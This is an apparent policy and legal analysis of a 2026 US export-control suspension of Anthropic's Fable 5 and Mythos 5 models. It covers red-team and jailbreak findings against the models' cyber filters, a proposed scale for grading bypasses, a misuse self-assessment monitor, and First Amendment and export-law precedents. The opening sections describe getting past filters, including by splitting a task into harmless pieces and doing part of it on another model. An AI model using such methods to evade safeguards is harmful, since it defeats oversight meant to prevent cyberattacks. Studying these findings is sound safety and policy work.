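The last group shows a limit that better training may not remove. Fable 5.1 received only pieces of the task, and no single piece warranted blocking. Anthropic expected that weaker models could produce comparable results without help, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. In cases where they could not, even a review of stored conversations would miss the part of the task done on someone else's model.

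Two other firms attacked Fable 5.1 with less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and obtained useful information for two of the dual-use questions. It also got the model to identify flaws in source code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but Anthropic now permits both. Much of what the Amazon researchers did in June would therefore no longer count as a bypass, which shows that a filter's measured reliability can improve because the company permits more.

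Anthropic chose and contracted most of these testers, and governments did less outside checking in one respect, because UK AISI did not get to test the 5.1 models before their release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the company to change its safeguards before launch. UK AISI's interim results on Fable 5 are also its latest on those filters, as its list of research posts up to 23 November 2026 includes no final results.

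In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, published in October, Anthropic researchers Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse right after its own reply. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they would not reveal a kind of attack that both systems miss.

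The method does not block anything, so a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time but does not deny a user an answer. Like Anthropic's review of stored conversations, it catches people only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has uncovered "large-scale misuse not identified by other methods". This is an admission from inside the company that its other safeguards had missed something substantial, though they do not say whether it involved cyberattacks or which models people misused.

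### Grading bypasses by severity

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at the June talks insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No model that UK AISI had assessed for its trends report would have met that standard. Counting bypasses is not a much better test, because the count depends on how many people are looking for them. A company that pays thousands of outsiders to attack its filters will seem less safe than one that pays nobody.

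People also disagree about what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a bypass of Fable 5 soon after the launch, and that the company replied it wasn't a real one. Officials who hear of a bypass learn almost nothing until they know what it unlocked.

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a bypass on four axes:

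- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-0 is informational, and the levels above it are low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so one critical bypass outweighs many low ones. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is expected, but they may not lower it.

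Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same bypass today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model would behave identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw and an attacker no longer needs the model to find it.

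According to Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models, the Amazon technique also gave no capability gain, so it would have scored CJS-0. UK AISI's partial bypass would score higher, at least for breadth, because it worked on several kinds of request. The two would be equal in a count of bypasses. A regulator who knew the scores would have reason to ignore the Amazon technique and follow UK AISI's bypass closely, even though the Amazon technique led to the ban.

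The scale has two weaknesses for this use. AI companies, which have an interest in low scores, are drafting it. The measured capability gain also depends on what the testers tried. A powerful technique tested only on easy code will look worthless, and it is still unclear whether this happened in the Amazon report.

A further problem is that a bypass scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find. That makes sense if the danger is that criminals will copy it from a website, but Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence users, who can spend months finding a bypass and would keep it secret. Assessors could raise the level to allow for this, but only for bypasses that someone has reported to them.

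## What must a government show to ban harmless use as a precaution?

If Fable 5's filters let some dangerous answers through, the government has a reason to restrict those answers. But it needs a prophylactic rule to also stop the Canadian lawyer from drafting a contract. Such a rule forbids harmless conduct because nobody can reliably separate it from harmful conduct. Airports adopted one after British police uncovered a plot in 2006 to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. They stopped passengers from carrying more than a small amount of any liquid because their scanners could not distinguish explosives from shampoo. Some airports have relaxed the limit since buying scanners that can distinguish them.

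### The argument step by step

Rozenshtein stated the prophylactic argument for the June directive in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has five steps, and each raises a different kind of question:

| Step | Kind of question | Where it stood in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the model's answers are dangerous | Factual | Agreed in general, but the two sides disputed what the reported bypass had produced |
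| The government may lawfully restrict those answers | Legal | Plausible for some answers, though the control list leaves out most finished exploits |
| The company cannot reliably separate them from the rest | Factual | Disputed |
| No lesser measure would do | Mostly factual | Lutnick gave no finding on it |
| The government may therefore stop all access | Legal | Disputed, because using a hosted model may not be an export |

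The conclusion does not follow from the four steps above it, because Commerce needs legal authority over the harmless use itself, however badly the filters work. Similarly, a city may ban drunk driving, but even if its police cannot catch every drunk driver, it cannot close the roads unless a law allows it to.

The step about separation also requires a judgment about how much failure is acceptable. Engineers can measure the error rate, but the government has to decide what rate is too high, given the harm a single answer could do.

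Export controls routinely cover harmless uses. A university abroad may need a licence for an advanced chip even if it only wants to forecast the weather. But the university can apply, explain what the chip is for and receive permission, so licensing can separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. That could not work for Fable 5, because it had hundreds of millions of users and licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Congress also set only a goal of deciding applications within about 30 days, and the June controls lasted eighteen days, so an application filed on the first evening might still have been pending when they ended.

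### Proportionality in European law

When a public authority in the European Union restricts what people may do, courts can apply a three-step test called proportionality. The measure must be suitable, meaning it can achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim as well. Its burden must also not be excessive compared with its benefit.

The June directive would probably have counted as suitable, since a foreign intelligence officer cannot use a model that is switched off. Necessity would have been harder to show, because a court could have asked why Anthropic had to stop translating letters when it might instead have refused only questions about software.

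Courts do not always apply a strict test. In *Fedesa* (1990), manufacturers argued before the European Court of Justice that a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals was neither suitable nor necessary. The Council of Ministers, which had imposed the ban, argued that allowing only some hormones would require costly checks that might not work. Rozenshtein identified the same argument for Fable 5, with query filters in place of hormone checks. The court upheld the ban and said it would strike down a measure of this kind only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate". But the Council had to defend its reasoning in public, and the manufacturers could try to rebut it.

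### The nearest limits in US export law

ECRA contains the closest equivalents to a proportionality test in US export law, which has no test by that name. Congress addressed them mainly to the executive branch. Section 4811 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) sets the policy of using export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" either to restrict items that would harm US security by contributing significantly to another country's military potential, or to advance foreign policy significantly.

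This statement of policy has more force than such statements often do, because Congress added that officials may use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the section. But the objectives conflict. Congress wanted a system that is transparent and predictable and that preserves American leadership in technology, but also one that can adapt to new threats and "swiftly interdict unapproved transfers". A judge would probably leave it to Commerce to balance these objectives.

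Commerce can also find support for a broad ban in the section's wording. Congress asked for controls "tailored to focus on" items that someone could use to pose a serious threat. Lutnick chose two models and left out Anthropic's other products. Commerce could argue that this is all the tailoring Congress required, because Congress asked it to choose items carefully, not to separate an item's harmful uses from its harmless ones.

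Section 4817, the part of ECRA on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited, makes that argument harder. The full text in the U.S. Code requires agencies to identify such technologies together, and to take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries are developing the technology;
- how controls may affect its development in the United States;
- how well controls limit its spread to other countries.

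When the Secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must also consider which countries already face restrictions, who might use the technology, and for what. An order that applies the same controls to Canada and Russia, and to contracts and exploits, shows little sign that he considered these factors.

The provisions correspond roughly to the European steps:

| European step | Nearest provision in ECRA | Main difference |
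|---|---|---|
| Suitable | The effectiveness of controls in limiting the technology's spread | Commerce must consider effectiveness but need not prove it |
| Necessary | Controls "only to the extent necessary" | Congress did not expressly require the least restrictive measure |
| Not excessive | The effects on the US economy and on domestic development | Harm to foreign users does not count by itself |

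In *AI Export Controls*, a law student's article written before the directive, Cremean (2025) argued from the three factors in section 4817 that any controls on AI should be narrow, and thought many controls on AI software would be ineffective. For Fable 5, the factors point in different directions. Anthropic's tests suggested that a Chinese model could find the flaws in the Amazon report, so a ban would not have kept that ability from anyone. But officials believed that no other company's model matched Mythos overall. If they were right, the ban denied foreign attackers a more capable model than they could get elsewhere.

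Nobody outside government knows whether Commerce considered the factors. Congress authorised interim controls, including by notifying a single company, on technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process. It required that process to include a period for public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of the House asked Commerce on 18 June whether it had followed these steps. The question is a good one, although the letter cites the wrong subsection for the steps.

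Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, maintained that the letter needed no interagency review, which is defensible if the letter rested on other powers. Elsewhere in ECRA, Congress told the Secretary to set up ways to tell individual companies that they need a licence, and did not attach the three factors to that process. The regulation on military-intelligence users does not mention the factors either. Commerce could also argue that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for public comment. BIS has complained about delay under section 4817 before. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, BIS stopped classifying technologies as either "emerging" or "foundational" because the distinction sometimes held up controls, but said it would keep applying the three factors.

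### What a court can still review

Someone who thinks a US agency has acted unreasonably can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge then examines the agency's record and sets the decision aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Congress exempted functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's rules on how agencies make decisions and from its chapter on judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

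Civil penalties are an exception. If Anthropic had ignored the letter and Commerce had tried to fine it, the company could have had a formal hearing. But wilful violations of ECRA can also lead to up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would challenge an order by ignoring it.

Courts can probably still hear claims that the order violates the Constitution, for instance the right to free speech, and claims that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the power Congress gave it. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court read a similar exemption in an earlier export statute as allowing both.

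Claims that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The phrase "only to the extent necessary" is probably too vague to count as a specific prohibition. A company would do better to argue that using a hosted model is not an export, or that Congress expressly barred the agency from controlling the material.

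Judges also tend to defer to the executive on security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Supreme Court noted that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs. Cremean's article concludes that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports. Courts defer more readily to predictions of danger than to an agency's view of what its statute means. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes independently of agencies, but it relied largely on the Administrative Procedure Act, including a section from which Congress had exempted export controls.

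Judges could examine the legal steps of the prophylactic argument, such as whether access is an export. They would have little power to examine its factual steps, such as whether the filters work, because Congress removed the review usually used to challenge an agency's facts. Yet in Rozenshtein's account, the justification for the ban depends on those facts.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion and its supplier, Anthropic, were both American, but The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada. Those developers would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 available to Americans. That helped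 Legion answer the objection that Anthropic, not the government, had cut it off.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek an order suspending it in the meantime. To get such an order, a company must normally show that it would otherwise suffer harm that could not be repaired later. Legion said competitive ground lost during the shutdown "cannot be regained after the fact". Anthropic, which had received the directive, did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for its cooperation.

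MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists claims that the directive exceeded ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The exemption in section 4821 was an immediate problem for the APA claim. Legion could have replied that the exemption covers only functions exercised "under" ECRA, and so does not cover an order outside ECRA. But it would first have had to prove its main claim, that the directive exceeded ECRA.

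Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports Legion's argument that no law Commerce might have relied on gave it the power to issue the directive. Lutnick's letter did not rely on IEEPA, but it was not officially public, and Legion evidently wanted to rule out every possible basis for the directive.

Rasser considered Legion's argument from the major questions doctrine the most consequential. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser describes it as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against tariffs the President had imposed under IEEPA. Switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users looks like a major question. Congress did clearly authorise Commerce to tell one company that it needs a licence, but it is unclear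 whether that power extends to people who merely use a model.

The tariff litigation also shows that a good legal argument is not enough. The Supreme Court sent the case of one importer, Learning Resources, back for dismissal because the lower court had lacked jurisdiction (Jillson, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*).

Legion's case ended before a court ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing, and Legion had dropped its suit by the end of July. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticisms of the June letters come from one side's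 lawyers. The firm's figure of 90 minutes to comply also appears in Legion's complaint, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that taking a man off the No Fly List did not end his lawsuit, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to restore the licence requirement. But a start-up that has its model back gains little from paying for such a case, so the government can impose a short ban and withdraw it before a court rules.

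### The exemption for informational materials

Legion's claim with the clearest basis in the statute was that Fable's outputs are "informational materials". The Berman Amendment added an exemption for these to IEEPA in 1988 so that economic sanctions would not block books, films and similar material. ECRA extends the exemption to export controls, so Harvard Law Review was wrong to describe it as a limit that the EAR lack. Congress repeated the exemption in section 4817, which Lutnick cited, and wrote there that the Secretary "may not control" technology covered by the exemption. A court might enforce a prohibition this specific even without ordinary judicial review.

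Legion also had a helpful precedent from the same courthouse. In 2020, a judge blocked Commerce from banning downloads of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the ban probably violated the exemption. But TikTok's users mostly exchange videos they made themselves, while Fable 5 generates its answers on request.

The government relied on the exemption to defend itself in a 2025 lawsuit over sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) argued that a ban on providing "services" to the prosecutor covered protected speech, despite the exemption. The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) used the exemption to argue that the plaintiffs had not shown that the sanctions restricted them at all. It would be awkward for the government to read the exemption more narrowly in Legion's case.

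The government would still have good arguments against Legion. ECRA defines technology as information, so if the exemption protected all information, Commerce could not control any technology. The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions, applies the exemption only to material that already exists, and an answer from Fable 5 does not exist until someone asks for it. The government could also cite the exemption's exclusion for some export-controlled information. But Congress defined that exclusion by referring to parts of a 1979 export law that it repealed when it passed ECRA, so the exclusion's scope is now open to argument.

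The exemption would probably do little for a user who wants unpublished know-how for writing exploits. It fits a translated letter or a summary of a court judgment much better. A precautionary ban would also block these harmless answers, so the exemption threatens the part of the ban that is hardest to defend.

### The case for acting first and proving later

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, summarises the government's case as "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later", and found it persuasive. Congress allowed for this approach by authorising interim controls and letters to single companies.

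Speed is a large part of the argument for a precautionary ban. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the bypass could be using it the next day, while a careful study of the filters takes weeks. Officials can restore a customer's access after two weeks, but they can't take back an exploit that a foreign service has obtained. If officials know from intercepted messages that such a service is trying to exploit the model, explaining this in public might reveal how they found out.

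Some made-up numbers show how a precaution can be worthwhile even if the feared attack is unlikely. Suppose that an attack would cost $100 billion. While the model stays on, the chance that it enables one is 3%, and a ban that costs $1 billion cuts this to 1%. The expected benefit is

(0.03 − 0.01) × $100 billion = $2 billion,

which is twice the cost of the ban. The government does not have to believe that an attack will probably happen.

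The same arithmetic shows why lesser measures matter. Suppose a narrower restriction costs $100 million and cuts the chance of an attack to 1.2%. Going from that restriction to the full ban costs another $900 million and prevents another 0.2 percentage points of risk, worth $200 million. The ban is therefore better than doing nothing but worse than the narrower restriction. If attackers can get the same help from another model, the ban may barely change the chance of an attack, in which case even an enormous possible loss does not justify it.

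A temporary order is easier to defend than a permanent one, because officials can use the time to replace guesses with evidence. Something like this happened in June. By the 26th, according to Axios, Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", and it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether.

### An order that nobody can test

The need for speed could explain why Lutnick acted on Friday without a finished study, but not why he gave no facts the following week. Harvard Law Review noted that his letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Without that information, Anthropic could not show that the government had made a mistake or know what to fix to get the order lifted. Officials met the company daily and may have told it more in private, but a customer such as Legion had no such meetings.

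Secrecy is a limited excuse for withholding evidence, because judges can read classified material in private. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned an order forcing a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The appeals court above the one where Legion sued held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, even though courts could not review the President's final decision. The best-known evidence against Fable 5 was Amazon's research paper, which Anthropic was able to pass to an outside expert.

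The ban also made it harder to find out whether it was needed. The Next Web reports that the ban cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. The institute had already got partway past the filters, and more days of work might have shown how serious the weakness was. Commerce could have exempted the institute immediately, as it later exempted more than 100 American institutions.

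The order applied "until further notice", which weakens the defence that it was temporary. The case for acting without proof weakens after the first day, as officials have time to investigate, while the harm from the shutdown keeps growing. An end date would have forced officials either to produce evidence or to allow access to the models again.

The government's silence also made it hard to rule out bad motives. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the directive while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. The President had signed an executive order on 2 June that, according to Rasser, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of frontier models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to the preclearance that the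 executive order had ruled out. This does not prove retaliation, since officials had a real report of a bypass. But Just Security pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to reduce it and whether other models might face the same treatment.

Rasser proposes that Congress allow a 72-hour emergency review of a reported bypass, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The June controls could have begun and ended before the written decision was due, so the proposal would need an earlier deadline for at least a short statement of reasons. Lutnick could have written one over the weekend, with the technical details in a classified annex. The statement would have had to explain what the model could do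 for an attacker, why the filters could not stop it, why nothing less than a ban would help, and when the ban would end.

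## What have US courts said about broad bans when a filter could do the job?

A court could have demanded such an explanation if the June directive restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, because judges can probably still hear constitutional claims about export controls. In free-speech cases, they have repeatedly decided whether the government may restrict a whole class of material when a narrower measure might block only the harmful part. The government has lost some of these cases and won others, and the outcome has depended heavily on whether it had to prove that the narrower measure would fail.

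### Is a model's answer speech?

US law is unsettled on whether a model's output is protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect what people use a model to create, but not to give the model speech rights. If an American journalist drafts a column with Fable 5, the column is the journalist's speech, just as it would be with a typewriter. It is less clear who is speaking when someone asks a question and only reads the answer. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot, rely on its users' right to receive the output.

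Dangerous answers have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. A court might treat step-by-step help with a cyberattack similarly. The free-speech argument against the June directive therefore rests mainly on the harmless answers it also blocked, such as translations and contracts.

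According to the Harvard Law Review, export rules already reflect First Amendment values by excluding widely available software and exempting informational materials. But neither provision clearly covers an answer that a model writes for one user, so the constitutional question remains.

Mark and Scher classify limits on API access as an administrative prior restraint, meaning that people need official permission before they speak. They think a well-designed approval system for AI models would probably survive in court. The Supreme Court set conditions for such systems in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films. A censor must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. Lutnick's letter included none of these safeguards. But the Court has not required them for permit systems that apply regardless of what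 people say, such as permits for large events in a park, and Commerce would argue that its order also applied regardless of content.

### When code counts as speech

Officials mainly feared code, and courts have disagreed about how to treat it since the 1990s. In two of the earliest cases, professors who wanted to publish their encryption source code challenged export controls. The EAR then required a licence to put certain encryption source code on the internet.

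*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) reproduces a court opinion that describes two cases about source code. In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that encryption source code is expressive as cryptographers use it, because they use it to share ideas and test each other's work. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and protected source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It thought judges should consider what code does only when they decide how far the government may regulate it.

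In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. Blackman and Flores, who represent the company, reproduce the opinion. New Jersey makes it a crime to send anyone in the state files that can program a printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. The court agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code". It rejected the comparison with music because a score cannot carry out a task just because someone has written it. It also said that robbing a bank does not count as speech, even if it may teach others how to rob one.

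Under the Third Circuit's test, judges consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain its files well enough for the court to apply the test. A federal judge in Florida adopted the same test two weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the Defense Distributed ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, provided judges find it expressive.

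Blackman and Flores asked the Supreme Court in August to adopt the rule from *Junger* instead. New Jersey first declined to respond, but filed a response on 25 November after the Court requested one in September, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). At the start of December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

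Under the Third Circuit's test, the First Amendment probably doesn't cover a finished exploit that Fable 5 sends to someone who only wants to run it. It might cover the same exploit with comments on each step if a teacher requested it to explain the flaw to students. To apply the test, a judge would need to know the user's purpose, which is often missing from the request.

The digital-rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns. This argument is persuasive for answers in ordinary language, but EFF's old principle that "code is speech" can no longer be relied on for working exploits, at least in the Third Circuit.

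### Foreign users, American speakers and American listeners

Most of the people the directive targeted could not rely on the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Congress had required groups that received federal money for fighting HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. American groups had defeated this condition on free-speech grounds in 2013, but the Court ruled that the government could still apply it to their foreign affiliates.

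The Canadian lawyer in Toronto would lose for the same reason. The Indian engineer in San Francisco would have a better case, because the Court recognised in 1945 that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech.

Anthropic could object that the order stopped an American company from speaking to foreigners. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), the Ninth Circuit rejected the government's suggestion that the First Amendment protects speech less when it is directed abroad. But Anthropic would have to show that Fable's answers are Anthropic's own speech, or rely on its users' rights.

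Americans can also claim a right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign mail that officials judged to be communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court found that even returning the card was too great a burden on the addressee's rights. In June, American users of Fable 5 had no comparable way to request access.

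Commerce could reply that it had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. A similar reply failed in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). The law in that case let cable companies either block sex channels completely or show them only at night. Most chose the night hours because they could not be sure their blocking would be complete. The Supreme Court treated the lost daytime viewing as an effect of the law, since many companies had no other reasonable way to comply (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Anthropic was in much the same position when it had about 90 minutes to find out which of its users were foreign.

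### Bans that failed under strict scrutiny

The more closely a law targets what people say, the more the government usually has to prove. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Courts typically apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to rules about things such as when or where people speak. For laws that mainly regulate conduct and only incidentally affect speech, they have sometimes used intermediate scrutiny and sometimes an even weaker test.

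The Court applied strict scrutiny in *Playboy*. Cable companies scrambled sex channels for households that had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes came through. Congress wanted to protect children from this "signal bleed". Most companies began showing the channels only at night, so nobody in their areas, including adults who lived alone, could watch them for two-thirds of the day.

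Under another section of the same law, any household could have a channel fully blocked free of charge. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for this, which the government argued showed that the option was ineffective. But requests might also have been low because people didn't know about the option or because signal bleed was rare. The government estimated that 39 million homes could be affected, but had not surveyed how many were. The Court ruled against the government by five votes to four, because "targeted blocking is less restrictive than banning" and the government had not proved that blocking would fail. It added that "the tie goes to free expression" when the evidence is evenly balanced.

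In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the government relied on reasoning very close to the prophylactic argument, though the case did not involve a filter. Congress had banned computer-generated images that appeared to show children in sexual situations, even if no child was involved. The government argued that it had to ban both these images and photographs of real abuse because prosecutors could not reliably tell them apart. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

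Under that principle, the government could not ban Fable 5 from providing translated letters just because exploits are hard to identify. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but left open an exception. He noted that the government had not shown that anyone had escaped conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated. If technology later made it impossible to prosecute people over real images, he thought the government might be able to restrict some lawful images too. Commerce could argue that it faced this situation in June, but it would need evidence that the filters could not separate exploits from harmless answers.

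The closest precedent on filters is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Under the Child Online Protection Act, operators of commercial websites faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting sexual material "harmful to minors". Operators could defend themselves by showing they had checked visitors' ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. The challengers proposed that parents install filtering software instead.

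The Court accepted that the software would block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones. But it voted five to four to keep the law on hold, because the government had to prove that filters were less effective than the law, not just that they had "some flaws". Nobody had given the trial judge figures on how often filters failed, and there was evidence that they worked better than the law. One witness estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, which the law did not reach. A commission that Congress had set up gave filters on servers a score of 7.4 for effectiveness, compared with 5.5 for credit-card checks.

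Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that filters were not an alternative to the law, because families could already buy them when Congress acted and children were still seeing pornography. He thought the Court should have asked whether adding age checks would work better than filters alone. The majority replied that the government could justify almost any restriction if it had to show only that the restriction added something to existing measures. It also said the government could do more to encourage the use of filters.

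Breyer's objection is stronger for Fable 5, because Anthropic's filters were running when Amazon's researchers found the bypass. Commerce could argue that it had already seen how well the narrower measure worked. But Anthropic retrained the filter within three weeks, so its performance on 12 June understated what filters could soon do. The Court had a similar concern in 2004, when the evidence about filters was five years old. It sent the case back for a trial partly so that both sides could update that evidence. After the trial, the lower courts struck the law down permanently.

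### Restrictions that survived

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Americans wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. Congress had made it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The Supreme Court agreed that the law restricted speech because of its content and applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny, but voted six to three to uphold the law as applied to this teaching.

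The majority accepted that harmless help was hard to separate from harmful help, because peaceful training could free up a group's resources for violence, give it legitimacy, or help it gain time in negotiations. The justices did not demand hard proof that this particular teaching would lead to an attack, and they gave weight to the views of Congress and the State Department. Commerce would probably rely on this case more than any other. But the law covered only organisations that the government had listed as terrorist, and Americans could still speak independently in support of them. The June directive covered every foreign person, nearly all of whom have no connection to any attacker.

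The Court also deferred to the government in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, where TikTok had about 170 million users. The company proposed narrower measures, including limits on data sharing and a security agreement with the government. Officials had negotiated at length over such an agreement but concluded it would not adequately protect Americans' data.

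The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law. It used intermediate scrutiny because Congress could justify the law by the risk of Chinese data collection, regardless of what anyone said on TikTok. Under that standard the government does not have to choose the least restrictive measure, and the justices unanimously upheld the law. The appeals court in Washington, which would also have heard any appeal in the Legion LegalTech case, had already upheld it even assuming that strict scrutiny applied. A broad restriction can therefore survive either test if the government has studied the alternatives and given reasons for rejecting them.

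Filters came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites to check that visitors are adults if at least a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. A trial judge had blocked the law partly because there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The 2004 case used essentially the same reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes that age checks did not appear at the time to be the least restrictive option.

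This time the Court upheld the age checks by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, it held that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults" and survives intermediate scrutiny. Texas therefore did not have to prove that filters would work less well. Under the test quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court sets new standards for restricting online adult sexual content*, the law had to advance important interests "unrelated to the suppression of free speech" and could not "burden substantially more speech than necessary".

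The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticises the decision in that case for letting courts apply different tests to burdens and bans. In *Playboy*, the Court had required the same strict test for both when a law targets content. In the case of Fable 5, the new distinction could help Anthropic as well as Commerce. An adult in Texas can see the website after proving their age, but no proof would have restored the Canadian lawyer's access to Fable 5. *Paxton* would therefore give more support to a rule requiring American users to prove their status than to Lutnick's ban.

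### What would Commerce have to prove about Fable 5's filters?

Nobody obtained a ruling on these questions in June, so the following comparison applies the older cases, which Rozenshtein did not cite.

| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The government's aim | A compelling interest | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech |
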